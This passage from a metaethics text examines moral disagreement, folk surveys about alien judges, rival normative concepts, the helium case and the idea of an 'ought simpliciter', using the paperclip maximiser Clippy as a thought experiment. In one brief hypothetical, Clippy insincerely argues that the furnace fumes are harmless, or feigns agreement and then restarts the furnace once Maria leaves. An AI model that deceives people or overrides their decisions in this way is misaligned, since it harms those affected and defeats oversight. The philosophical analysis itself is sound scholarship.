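Such a definition would do little harm to Yudkowsky's or Boyd's view, since Clippy could still have accurate beliefs about which acts are right, whatever we call those beliefs. Universal internalism would be a problem for them, because it concerns anyone who understands the moral truth. The survey results slightly favour their side on this point. In the version where Anna lacks empathy, 76% of the online participants said that she understood it was wrong not to take the charitable phone. But only half of a group of American students agreed, and both groups were considering Anna rather than a paperclip maximiser.

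## When does a conflict count as a disagreement?

Maria and Clippy can both know that running the furnace all night is wrong and still fight over the switch. Stevenson would call this a disagreement and Yudkowsky would not, even if both described the fight in the same way. This is partly because "disagree" can refer to several different relations between people.

### Beliefs that cannot both be true

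On the simplest account, two people disagree only if they hold beliefs that cannot both be true, which Stevenson called disagreement in belief. Khoo and Knobe (2018), in *Moral disagreement and moral semantics*, call two claims *exclusionary* if at least one of them must be false. If Gabe says that 3,677 is a prime number and Amanda replies "No, it isn't", their claims are exclusionary. If someone in Australia says "It's raining here" and someone in Boston says "It's not raining here", their claims are not exclusionary, and it would be odd for the second speaker to begin with "No".

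Yudkowsky's two conditions, a shared subject and the possibility of error, fit this account. But people can contradict each other without meaning exactly the same thing by a word. In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, Plunkett and Sundell (2013) describe one speaker who says that John is not tall, meaning tall for a philosopher, and another who says that he is, meaning tall for a basketball player. They can't both be right, because anyone who is tall for a basketball player is also tall for a philosopher. This helps relativists a little, but not with Maria and Victor, whose claims about Tom can both be true.

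People also talk of disagreement when nobody has said anything false. If Cody says "Let's get a coffee" and Sally says "No, let's get a beer", neither has made a claim. If Cody says that John ate some of the cookies and Sally says "No, John ate all of the cookies", what Cody literally said is true, and Sally is objecting to his suggestion that some are left. Someone who favours the simple account can reply that these exchanges have special features that ordinary moral disputes lack. Khoo and Knobe accept that this reply is reasonable, so they went on to test ordinary moral disputes.

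### States that one person could not hold together

The philosopher John MacFarlane describes another test, which doesn't require both parties to have beliefs. Roughly, I disagree with your attitude if I couldn't adopt it without giving up some attitude of my own. Bob thinks abortion is wrong, so he can't adopt Sally's belief that it isn't without giving up his own. The test also applies to plans and preferences, and it resembles Dreier's suggestion about how Maria and Clippy might disagree.

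If we apply the test to every attitude, it counts too many conflicts as disagreements. A woman who loves the taste of coriander could not also loathe it, as her husband does, but most people would say only that the couple have different tastes. Beliefs about oneself cause another difficulty. Ben thinks "I'm hungry" while Maya thinks "I'm not hungry", and nobody could sensibly think both at once, yet Ben and Maya don't disagree. We can answer that Ben believes that *Ben* is hungry, which Maya could believe too.

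That answer works for hunger, but it requires us to know what each person believes before we can use the test, and philosophers dispute what people believe in moral cases. Maria can accept everything Victor believes if by "right" he just means that the order gets filled, but not if he means what she does. Either way, she could not adopt his plan for the furnace alongside her own, so the test gives a clear result about their plans but an uncertain one about their moral beliefs.

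### Being in disagreement and having an argument

Herman Cappelen and John Hawthorne distinguish the state of being in disagreement from the activity of disagreeing. People can be in the state without ever meeting. Plunkett and Sundell give the example of David Lewis and Hegel, who disagreed about how to do philosophy even though Hegel died more than a century before Lewis was born.

People can also engage in the activity of disagreeing without being in a state of disagreement. Khoo and Knobe describe two speakers who believe the same thing, one of whom denies it to be polite. For example, a host might say that her soup is too salty, and a guest who agrees might reply, "No, it isn't".

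Most philosophers would say that people argue because they are already in a state of disagreement, meaning that their beliefs or plans conflict. Khoo and Knobe tentatively suggest reversing this explanation, so that I am in disagreement with you if I am disposed to reject things you say or would say. On this proposal, disagreement can go in only one direction. If Sue is wrong about Jim's surname but would accept his correction immediately, Jim disagrees with her but she doesn't disagree with him. That sounds acceptable for surnames, but the proposal would not work for Clippy, because what Clippy is disposed to say depends on how many paperclips will result. It might argue at length that the fumes are harmless, without believing it, because the furnace keeps running while Maria listens. It might equally agree with everything she said and switch the furnace back on when she left.

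### Arguing over what a word should mean

Two people can keep arguing even though both are right about the facts, because they mean different things by the same word. Suppose a village fair offers a prize for the best home-made cake, and Priya enters one baked from a packet mix. Joan says it isn't home-made, and Priya says it is. Priya uses the word for any cake baked at home, while Joan uses it only for cakes made from basic ingredients such as flour and eggs. They agree about everything that happened in Priya's kitchen, and what each says is true in her own sense of the word.

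Yet explaining the two senses to them would not end the argument, as it would if one had used "bank" to mean a riverbank and the other to mean a financial institution. Only a home-made cake can win the prize, so it matters which cakes the judges call home-made. Each woman is pressing for her own usage just by using the word that way.

Plunkett and Sundell call this a *metalinguistic negotiation*. The speakers convey how people ought to use a word by using it rather than talking about it, and their real disagreement is about which use is best in the circumstances. They may not realise they are doing this. Plunkett and Sundell aim to show that philosophers can't infer directly from the fact that people disagree that they mean the same thing. Hare made that inference about the missionary, and others make it in the Twin Earth argument. Plunkett and Sundell don't claim that all moral disputes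 are metalinguistic negotiations.

Relativists, and realists who think that Twins use "right" for a different property, need to explain why the visitor and the Twin would keep arguing about Ana's boat after fully learning each other's vocabulary. According to the proposal, they would keep arguing because people on both planets blame anyone who fails to do what they call "right", so it matters a good deal which acts the word covers.

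But Maria's argument with Victor is only partly like the one about the cake. When the judges decide what counts as home-made, they also decide whether Priya can win. If Victor agreed to use "right" as Maria does but still ran the furnace all night, she would gain nothing she cared about. She cares how he uses the word only because people usually act on what they call right.

Very basic words such as "should" raise a further difficulty. If Maria and Victor mean different things by "should", they may also mean different things when they say how people *should* use it, and then they don't even share the question about usage. Plunkett and Sundell can still find a disagreement, because they count conflicting desires and intentions as well as conflicting beliefs. But then the conflicting desires, rather than the negotiation over the word, explain most of the dispute.

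### Five conflicts compared

The table applies these accounts to five conflicts, assuming that the visitor and the Twin use "right" for different properties and that Clippy knows what is right but doesn't care.

| Conflict | Contradictory beliefs? | States one person could not combine? | An argument? | Negotiating over a word? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob and Sally on abortion | Yes, if they mean the same by "wrong" | Yes, if they mean the same by "wrong" | Yes | Only if they mean different things |
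| The visitor and the Twin on Ana's promise | No | Beliefs no, plans for Ana yes | Yes | Plausibly |
| Maria and Clippy on how many paperclips the furnace will make | Yes | Yes | If they discuss it | No |
| Maria and Clippy on what is right | No | Beliefs no, plans for the furnace yes | Only if arguing helps Clippy | No |
| A paperclip maximiser and a pencil maximiser | No | Yes, since each has only one final aim | No, though they might bargain | No |

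The Clippy that misread the moral arguments has a false belief, so its conflict with Maria is a disagreement, like the conflict about the number of paperclips.

The result for the two maximisers depends on their wanting nothing else. If one agent wanted plenty of paperclips and another wanted plenty of pencils, without either ruling out the other product, a single person could easily have both desires. The two agents might still fight over the last tonne of steel. Agents can therefore get in each other's way without disagreeing by MacFarlane's test.

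We can avoid much of the confusion about Maria and Clippy by saying what they disagree about. They disagree about what to do with the furnace, if incompatible plans are enough for disagreement, but not about what is right. Stevenson and Yudkowsky could both accept this description. The choice between accounts of disagreement matters more when philosophers treat an impression of disagreement as evidence about meaning. They then need to know whether people who say "those two disagree" also think one of them must be wrong.

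### Asking people about the Pentars

Early experiments suggested that people treat moral conflicts as disagreements about a fact. In 2004, Shaun Nichols told participants about John, who says it is okay to hit people just because you feel like it, and Fred, who says it isn't. About 78% said that one of them was right and the other wrong, rather than that there was no fact of the matter.

In *Folk Moral Relativism*, Sarkissian, Park and colleagues (2011) suspected that participants answered this way because they pictured two people much like themselves. If one person says January is a winter month and another says it isn't, we assume one of them is mistaken until we learn that the second lives in Australia. To test this, the researchers varied who was judging.

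In their first study, 223 students at Baruch College in New York read about a man who kills his youngest child because he finds the child unattractive, and about Dylan, who tests a new knife by stabbing a passer-by. A classmate thinks each act is wrong, but another judge thinks it is permissible. For some students, the other judge was Sam, an ordinary student at their college. For others, he was a Mamilon, from an isolated warrior tribe in the Amazon. For the rest, he was a Pentar, an extraterrestrial with no interest in friendship or love. The Pentars' main goal, which is similar to Clippy's, is "to increase the total number of equilateral pentagons in the universe".

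The students then rated the statement that at least one of the two judges must be wrong, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). The average was 5.4 for Sam, 4.4 for the Mamilon and 3.2 for the Pentar. Answers varied widely within each group (the standard deviations were all above 2), so these averages don't describe a typical student.

Five more studies dealt with possible explanations:

- Perhaps American students are reluctant to criticise other cultures. In a study of 151 students in Singapore, the averages followed the same pattern, but the effect was much weaker. The judge's identity accounted for about 4% of the variation in answers, compared with 16% in New York.
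- Perhaps participants would be more consistent if they could compare the cases. When 61 students at the College of Charleston rated all three, the averages were 5.2, 4.3 and 3.7, so they seem to have been content to treat the judges differently.
- Perhaps people thought that different rules apply in different places. For 118 students, the killer and the stabber were either American or Algerian. This made no overall difference, though students were especially likely to say that someone must be wrong when both judges and the wrongdoer were American.
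- Perhaps participants would say that a Mamilon can't be wrong about anything. The researchers asked 88 students at Duke University about milder wrongs, such as robbing the Red Cross to pay for a holiday, and about plain facts. The average was 3.3 for the wrongs but 5.5 when the Mamilon believed that pasta grows on trees or that Napoleon flew into battle in a helicopter.
- Perhaps "wrong" suggested poor reasoning rather than a false belief. Among another 90 Duke students, the average for "at least one of their beliefs must be incorrect" was 2.9 in the moral cases and 4.7 in the factual ones. The pattern reversed when the question was whether one of the judges lacked good reason for the belief, with averages of 4.4 and 3.0.

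In the last study, participants were less willing to call a moral belief incorrect than a factual one, but more willing to say that someone had no good reason for it. This shows that they weren't simply excusing the Mamilon for his upbringing.

### Disagreeing without anyone being wrong

Khoo and Knobe borrowed the story about Dylan and the knife to separate two questions that earlier researchers had treated as one. In their version, one of three speakers (Sam, a Mamilon or a Pentar) says that Dylan didn't do anything morally wrong. Jim overhears and says, "No, Dylan did do something morally wrong."

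In the first experiment, some of the 248 online participants said whether at least one of the two judgements must be incorrect, and the others said whether it was appropriate for Jim to reject the claim by saying "No". In a second experiment, which left out Jim's "No", 521 people were asked directly whether the speakers disagreed. Everyone answered on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Study and statement | Same culture | Mamilon | Pentar |
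|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkissian and colleagues' first study: at least one must be wrong | 5.4 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Khoo and Knobe's first experiment: at least one must be incorrect | 5.1 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Khoo and Knobe's first experiment: saying "No" was appropriate | 5.6 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Khoo and Knobe's second experiment: at least one must be incorrect | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Khoo and Knobe's second experiment: the speakers disagree | 6.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

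So participants were about as ready to say that Jim disagreed with a Pentar as with a Mamilon or a fellow student, but less ready to say that either he or the Pentar must be incorrect. In a third experiment, with 299 people, this gap appeared when Jim and a Pentar discussed the stabbing (5.1 for saying "No" and 3.7 for "incorrect"), but was not significant when they discussed Napoleon and his helicopter (5.6 and 5.2).

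Khoo and Knobe conclude that a theory of moral language should allow for disagreements in which both speakers are correct. Their results are some evidence against the argument from disagreement to contradiction. But each participant answered only one of the two questions, so the study doesn't show that any participant thought Jim and the Pentar disagree and are both correct. The average ratings for "incorrect" in the Pentar cases, from 3.7 to 4.2, are also close to the middle of the scale, so many participants presumably thought that someone had to be wrong.

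Khoo and Knobe need to explain what the speakers are doing if they aren't contradicting each other. They suggest that anyone who makes a claim is also proposing a change to what people in the conversation take for granted. When Nate says that the capital of Delaware is Dover, he proposes that everyone present accept this, and when Halley denies it, Halley proposes the opposite. Two proposals can conflict even if both claims are true. This is a plausible account of arguments, including Priya and Joan's, but it leaves open whether Maria and Clippy disagree while they silently struggle over the switch.

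### Did everyone picture the same stabbing?

In *Folk Moral Objectivism*, Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021) offered a simpler explanation of the answers about Pentars. Participants might have assumed that a Pentar didn't understand what Dylan had done. If the Pentar thought the passer-by had agreed to be stabbed, for example, it and the classmate were judging different acts, and each could be right about the act they had in mind.

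To test this, they repeated one of the earlier studies with 615 American adults recruited online. Average agreement that someone must be wrong again fell with distance, from 5.8 for a fellow American to 4.9 for a Mamilon and 4.3 for a Pentar. Agreement that the other judge understood that Americans don't like to be killed, or that the passer-by didn't want to be stabbed, also fell, from 5.7 to 4.5 and 3.4. Participants who thought the judge understood this were more likely to say that someone must be wrong. But clear differences between the three judges remained after the researchers allowed for this, so they couldn't show that misunderstanding explains everything.

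They then rewrote the story so that Dylan's counterpart stabs "an innocent person on the street against their will", and asked 244 new participants to choose one of three answers. When the other judge was American, 82% chose "Only Sam's thought is correct", compared with 74% when he was a Mamilon and 53% when it was a Pentar. In the Pentar case, 28% said that both were correct and 19% that there was no truth of the matter.

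A further study, with 238 participants, changed only the description of the Pentars. Of those who read that Pentars feel no love or pain and don't understand that human beings dislike being stabbed, 48% said that only Sam was correct. That rose to 70% when the Pentars felt nothing but did understand, and to 74% when they also had feelings. This supports the explanation, but the wording of the Pentars' opinion also changed. The study described the Pentars who understood as thinking the stabbing was not wrong "even if it causes the innocent person undesirable pain", and that reminder may have made their opinion sound worse.

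In two final studies, Sousa and colleagues asked whether an outsider would be correct to condemn something the Mamilons accept. Between 81% and 92% of participants said yes if the act was unjust, such as killing a healthy child for being unattractive. Between 37% and 66% said yes if the act was meant to seem less unjust, such as stabbing a young man as a rite of passage. This suggests that most people apply at least some of their moral judgements to a culture that rejects them.

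These experiments are a better test of whether people think a remote tribe can be wrong about injustice. They are less useful for thinking about Clippy, because the rewritten stories no longer mention that the Pentars want pentagons. Participants considered an alien with unusual feelings or poor understanding, but not one that understands human suffering and wants something else. The researchers also acknowledge that they made several changes at once and can't tell exactly which of them led more people to say that only Sam was correct.

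### Why else might people say that both are right?

People may also choose an answer because of how it makes them look. In *Signaling (in)tolerance*, Moss, Montealegre and colleagues (2025) propose that saying "we could both be right" signals tolerance of people who disagree, while saying "one of us must be wrong" signals intolerance. Participants in their experiments saw relativists as more tolerant and empathic, and as better company, but saw objectivists as more serious about morality. Their preference between the two on a particular issue depended on whether the person shared their moral view.

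Participants also changed their answers when the researchers asked them to respond in the way that would most impress someone who agreed or disagreed with them. But just telling them that such a person would evaluate them had no effect. So people know how these answers come across, but it is less clear that they choose them for that reason. Moss and colleagues had thought tolerance might explain the answers about Pentars, but they find Sousa and colleagues' criticism of those results convincing.

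How researchers ask the question matters too. In *Exploring Metaethical Commitments*, Uttich, Tsai and Lombrozo gave 384 Americans a version of Sarkissian and colleagues' question in which the other judge might be someone from the eighteenth century who saw nothing wrong with slavery. They also asked whether moral statements are better described as opinions or as true or false. The two measures correlated differently with other beliefs, such as the belief that humanity makes moral progress. We might expect this if most people have no settled theory of moral truth and work out an answer to each question as it comes.

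### What the answers can show about meaning

Khoo and Knobe point out that researchers can learn about a word from people's answers even if the answers are false. Suppose someone says "The speed of light here is 186,000 miles per second", and a person somewhere else says "The speed of light here is not 186,000 miles per second". Whether people think one of the speakers must be incorrect depends partly on what they believe about light. But if we know those beliefs, we can learn something from their answers about how they understand "here", even if the beliefs are false.

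The same example shows why it is hard to draw conclusions from one answer. Someone who thinks the speed of light is the same everywhere will say that one of the speakers must be mistaken, even though "here" refers to a different place for each of them. Similarly, a participant might think that "wrong" is always relative to a standard, but that no standard anyone could have permits random stabbing. She would say that the classmate or the Mamilon must be mistaken, so researchers would count her as an objectivist.

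The answer that both could be correct is just as ambiguous. A relativist would give it, but so might a reader who agreed with Yudkowsky. She might think the Pentar's word has something to do with pentagons and is wrongly translated as "permissible", so the Pentar has said nothing false about morality. To tell these readers apart, researchers would need to ask what participants thought the Pentar meant. The high ratings for "the speakers disagree" count somewhat against the translation reading, since people don't usually say that two speakers disagree if they think the speakers are discussing different subjects. But participants may have been responding to the form of the conversation, in which one speaker says Dylan did wrong and the other says he didn't.

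The results are therefore most useful against philosophers who treat it as obvious that people see a contradiction in every moral disagreement. Horgan and Timmons need readers to think that the visitor and the Twin disagree in a way that requires a shared concept, but people seem able to see a disagreement without being sure that either side is wrong. The evidence comes from English speakers, mostly American students and people recruited online, responding to only a few stories. It can't show whether there are moral truths. Sousa and colleagues note that even people who say only one judge is correct may not believe in moral facts that exist independently of us. They may simply find the other answer absurd, as someone can be certain that 2 + 2 = 4 without a theory of what numbers are.

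None of these three teams asked about a mind quite like Clippy, either. Their Pentars always thought that the stabbing was permissible or not wrong. It would be interesting to ask people what Jim and a Pentar disagree about when the Pentar fully accepts that the stabbing was wrong but would do the same itself for one more pentagon.

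## Is there a further question about which standard to follow?

Suppose nobody in the story has a false belief. Maria knows which use of the wire is right, Clippy knows which use yields the most paperclips, and each accepts the other's answer. Maria acts on the first answer and Clippy on the second. Does anything make Maria's standard the one to follow, apart from the fact that she and we follow it?

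### "Ought" and "twin-ought"

The question is harder to dismiss if we replace Clippy with the Twins, who use their moral words to decide what to do and whom to blame, as we do. If, as some realists assume, the Twins' "ought" refers to a different property from ours, we can call their word "twin-ought". Ana has learned both languages. She knows that she ought to lend her boat to the family and that she twin-ought to keep her promise to the fisherman, but she cannot do both.

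Eklund's *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts* (2026) restates this problem from his book *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017). The problem arises when two words have the same *normative role* but refer to different properties. A word's normative role is whatever distinguishes the use of words like "ought" and "right" from the use of other words, such as their part in settling what to do.

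The shared role is essential. In his review of *Choosing Normative Concepts*, McPherson explains why with a character called Bad Guy, who has bad motives and does bad things. If Bad Guy's norms were just the rules of a horrible game he loved, we could criticise him for choosing to play it. But suppose his community uses a word as we use "ought", and everything he does fits it perfectly. Whenever we truly say that he ought not to have done something, he can truly reply that, in his sense of the word, he did what he ought to have done. McPherson calls this symmetry alarming.

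Ana might tell herself that our standard is the right one. That is true, but it only tells her that she ought to do what she ought to do, which she already knew. A Twin can say just as truly that she twin-ought to do what she twin-ought to do. If Ana looks for a reason to prefer our standard, she will find reasons for ours and twin-reasons for the Twins'. The same happens with "better" and "justified", if these words have twins too. Each attempt to justify the choice uses another word that needs the same justification.

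Saying that the Twins' standard is right for them doesn't help. This may only mean that their standard favours keeping the promise, which Ana already knew. Or it may mean that people ought to follow whatever standard their community accepts. That is a moral claim in our language, and a doubtful one, since it implies that slave-owners whose communities accepted slavery ought to have gone on owning slaves. It also wouldn't settle which standard Ana should follow, because she belongs to both communities.

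Perhaps reality privileges one of the standards. Eklund asks what "privileged" means. If it means that we ought to use the standard, the Twins can say that theirs is twin-privileged. If it describes some non-normative feature, such as marking a deeper division in nature, Ana can ask why that feature should decide what she does with her boat, since one property could be more fundamental than another and still matter less.

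Eklund doesn't think this refutes moral realism as philosophers usually define it, since there can be objective truths about both what Ana ought to do and what she twin-ought to do. It is a problem for the *ardent realist*, who also thinks reality favours some actions over others. McPherson complains that Eklund names no ardent realists and describes their view only in metaphors. He also thinks the symmetry will trouble many people who reject ardent realism.

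### Can a realist break the symmetry?

An ardent realist could deny that "twin-ought" is possible. On Wedgwood's theory, for example, a word's role in deciding what to do fixes its reference, so the Twins' word would refer to the same property as ours. Eklund takes this strategy more seriously than the others, but he thinks a similar problem would return. We can imagine people who guide their lives with words whose roles differ somewhat from those of ours, and then ask which whole system of words to use.

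Hare held that moral judgements prescribe actions, apply to everyone in the same situation and override other considerations. He tried to derive a form of consequentialism from these features. Even if the derivation worked, other people might make judgements with slightly different features and derive something else. Hare would still have to explain why we should make moral judgements rather than judgements of the other kind.

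McPherson (2018), in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*, argues that fixing reference by role does nothing to secure ardent realism, and that the ardent realist can answer Eklund without it. In an earlier review of Eklund, he objected that Eklund takes only a paragraph to reject the most obvious answer, that our words refer to genuinely normative properties and the rival words don't. Eklund rejected it because the rivals could claim that their words refer to genuinely twin-normative properties. Realists may reasonably want a longer argument before they give up this answer.

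They could also insist that one standard is privileged in a way nobody can put into words. Eklund calls this rather desperate, because presumably nobody could think it either.

He suspects that there may be no further question of fact. Another possibility is that Ana's remaining question is practical, and that she answers it by deciding what to do. Clarke-Doane takes this view, and says that the underlying problem concerns action rather than truth or reference. This fits Ana's position well, because even after learning every fact about both standards, she still has to decide what to do about the fisherman and the family. But if she hoped to discover which standard she ought to follow, this view implies that there is no such fact to discover.

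### What Clippy's behaviour can show

On Yudkowsky's purely factual picture, Clippy never considers what is justified, so its failure to prefer our values is no evidence against them, however clever Clippy is. Yudkowsky thinks the same would hold if Clippy did rank justifications, because whether something is justified is one of our questions, and Clippy would be ranking by paperclips instead.

This fully answers the argument from Clippy's cleverness and explains why Eklund's problem is hard to raise about Clippy. "Clipright" doesn't have the role of "ought", so it is no more a rival to our word than the rules of Bad Guy's game would be.

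But the answer doesn't cover the guilt-ridden clipmakers, who do have a counterpart of our "justified" and use it to question themselves after an idle day. If their values would survive ideal reflection, the fixed-subject view implies that their question differs from ours and that each group can answer its own question correctly. When Maria asks how she should use the wire, Yudkowsky can say that she should mend the barrier because otherwise people will drown. A clipmaker elder can give the matching answer in his own language.

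So in their case Yudkowsky declines to answer the further question but does not dissolve it. This is defensible, since nobody has stated the question without using one side's own terms. Maria may not feel that anything is missing, because she decides by asking what is right and has no desire to make paperclips. Ana has more reason to feel it, because she cares about both the family's happiness and her promise.

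### Should we be maximising helium?

The opposite worry is that moral facts might have full authority and still have nothing to do with what we care about. In *Alienation and meta-ethics* (2021), Carlsmith asks us to suppose that what we ought to do, all things considered, is to produce as much helium as possible. Future philosophers find an airtight proof of this, and aliens who care about helium are appalled that we waste our time on games and love affairs instead of making more. We understand the proof perfectly but are not moved by it.

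Some people might make helium anyway, just because it is the right thing to do. They might raise their children to like it, or try to rewire their own brains to like it. Carlsmith stipulates that these people understand everything about helium, though it is tempting to imagine that they have missed something. He admits that the case may be confused. It is hard to imagine what could prove that helium is the highest good without also helping us see its appeal.

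He uses the case to compare three views:

- *Externalist realism*, in his sense, says that what we should do doesn't depend on our values, and that perfect understanding might leave us unmoved by it. Clippy should promote people's flourishing, or whatever the true standard requires, but would still want paperclips on reflection.
- *Internalist realism* agrees that the truth doesn't depend on our values, but says that anyone who fully understood it would come to care. Clippy would change its mind.
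- *Internalist anti-realism* says that what we should do is whatever we would care about if we understood everything. Clippy should make paperclips.

Only the first view allows the helium case. Carlsmith finds the second the most appealing, but he doesn't see how learning a fact could change a mind's motives regardless of what they were before. On the third, we can fight or trade with Clippy, but we have to give up the hope that Clippy cares about the wrong things "in the eyes of the universe". That hope seems very similar to Eklund's ardent realism.

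Carlsmith thinks the most important division is between the first view and the other two. Suppose you wake up in Hell, where demons tell you that your punishment is just and that God wants you not to escape. On the second and third views, your wisest self would wholeheartedly support whatever you should do. On the first, it might be true that you should stay in your cell, and you might never see why, however wise you became.

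One reader of the post, an externalist realist, said he would conclude that his motives were broken and try to repair them. Carlsmith thought this made sense, but still found it strange that someone could understand everything about reality yet be unable to see what was good about helium.

The helium case is a problem mainly for non-naturalists, who think moral facts are a separate kind of fact. It doesn't threaten every theory on which an agent can know what is right and not care. Boyd thinks goodness consists of things that meet human needs, and Yudkowsky ties rightness to what we would value on reflection, so neither has to worry that goodness or rightness will turn out to be helium.

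Chappell defends the non-naturalists in *Ruling out Helium-Maximizing* (2021). He says that the basic truths about value could not have been otherwise, and that we already know well-being matters for its own sake and helium doesn't. He thinks the best explanation of why it would be wrong to devote ourselves to helium is that people matter, not that we could never care about helium. If somebody wanted only helium, even after ideal reflection, we would want to say that he was mistaken. We can say that only if a person's values can be wrong even after ideal reflection.

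Chappell's view also leaves room for smaller surprises. Someone might be disposed to reject the idea that benefits matter more when they go to people who are badly off, however much she reflects on it. Chappell thinks she should still be open to the possibility that it is true.

This is a good reply to the charge that non-naturalists have to take helium seriously. But it depends on our knowing that well-being matters, and Carlsmith's aliens would be just as confident about helium. Unlike Ana's two standards, the two views here are about the same property, so at least one must be false. The non-naturalist therefore avoids Eklund's symmetry between two sets of truths, but has to explain why we are the ones with the knowledge. (Chappell offers an explanation elsewhere.)

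### No "ought" above the others

If we learned that we should maximise helium, we might still ask why we should do so. If "should" means "should, all things considered", what we learned already answers the question. But the question makes sense if we mean something more specific, such as whether maximising helium would be good for us. Some philosophers think that only these more specific questions make sense.

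Baker, in *Skepticism about Ought Simpliciter*, uses the example of Gyges, a man in a story of Plato's who can gain a throne by murdering the king. In terms of self-interest, Gyges ought to kill him. Morally, he ought not to. It is tempting to ask what he ought to do *simpliciter*, meaning full stop, but Baker points out that Gyges's trouble came from having too many oughts. A third one will settle the conflict only if it has some special authority, and Baker can't find a satisfactory account of what that authority would be:

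- If it is the "ought" we ought to follow, we can ask which "ought" that second one is.
- If it is the one that actually moves Gyges to act, a strong enough desire would do just as well.
- If it is the one that takes everything into account, another standard could take the same things into account and weigh them differently.
- If it adds up reasons of every kind, it has to include those that come from social codes. A mafioso would then have a genuine reason to torture an informer, even if he had come to hate the Mafia.

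Copp had argued for a similar conclusion. Suppose morality is the supreme standard. If it comes first only by its own standard, that shows little, because self-interest also comes first by its own standard. If it comes first by some other standard, that other standard would have to be supreme for its ranking to settle anything, and then morality would not be supreme. Baker finds a gap in this argument, since a standard might be supreme without any ranking making it so. His own objection to the idea of a supreme standard is that we don't know what "supreme" means.

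Baker's view implies that Clippy morally ought to shut the furnace down and that, by the standard of paperclip production, it ought to keep the furnace running. There is no further "ought" about which standard to follow. We can still side with morality. Evan Tiffany, whose work Baker discusses, compares this to supporting one hockey team over another without believing that a deep philosophical truth justifies the choice. The comparison understates how serious the commitment is, but Tiffany's view is compatible with fighting hard for our side, as Foot's volunteers did.

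Baker thinks defenders of "ought simpliciter" owe us an explanation because it is a philosophers' term. That seems too quick. A woman who tells a friend, "I know it's wrong, and I know it would save my business, so what should I do?" is speaking ordinary English, and she seems to want a single answer. Baker can reply that she needs help with a decision and isn't missing any fact about the world. This is close to the suggestion that Ana can only decide.

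Sceptics also have to explain their own advice. McPherson and Plunkett (2025), in *After Metaethics*, argue that when we ask which moral words we should use, we have strong motives to appeal to norms with real authority. If a sceptic tells us we should stop talking about what we ought to do "full stop", we can ask which "should" he means. He might say he is addressing only people who want to think clearly, which is consistent but gives nobody else a reason to listen. Believers in authority also face a difficulty. McPherson and Plunkett (2024), in *Fragmentation of Authoritative Normativity*, make an initial case that authoritative concepts may deeply conflict with each other. If they do, Gyges could find an "ought" with real authority on each side.

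### Three meanings of "normative"

Finlay doubts that philosophers who argue about "normativity" are all discussing the same thing. In his view, every "ought" describes how an act relates to some end or rule. Some thoughts about what a person ought to do strike us as special because somebody cares about the end. That somebody may be the person thinking the thought, the person it is about, or the philosopher classifying it. The table applies this view to a philosopher who sides with the neighbours.

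| Thought | Does the thinker share the end? | Does the agent? | Does the philosopher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria: "I ought to shut the furnace down, if the neighbours are to live." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maria: "Clippy ought to shut it down, if the neighbours are to live." | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maria: "Clippy ought to run it all night, if it is to make the most paperclips." | No | Yes | No |
| Victor: "Maria ought to leave it running, if the order is to be filled." | Yes | No | No |

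Finlay thinks expressivists use the first column, philosophers who base reasons on an agent's desires use the second, and believers in objective authority use the third without noticing. Everyone agrees about the first thought, so they seem to share a subject. He compares the three approaches to flat maps of the globe, which all have to distort something. None is the objectively correct choice, and each is useful for some purposes.

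On this view, we feel that Maria's standard has authority over Clippy because we share her concern and mistake it for something outside us. Finlay compares this to the brief impression, when a train stops, that the world outside is still moving. The comparison shows how such an illusion could arise, but it doesn't show that the authority is an illusion. We know the impression of movement is false because we can check that the train has stopped. To show that the authority is also an illusion, Finlay relies on his claim that his theory explains everything else about how we think and talk.

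Finlay acknowledges that the hardest case for him may be a person who wonders what her final ends ought to be. Suppose Maria asks herself whether she ought to care about the villagers. She can test that concern against others, such as her love for her brother or her dislike of cruelty. But if she sets all her concerns aside at once, then on Finlay's theory no end remains to complete the "ought", so she has not asked a definite question. Parfit would have said that she has, and that she ought to care because the villagers are suffering.
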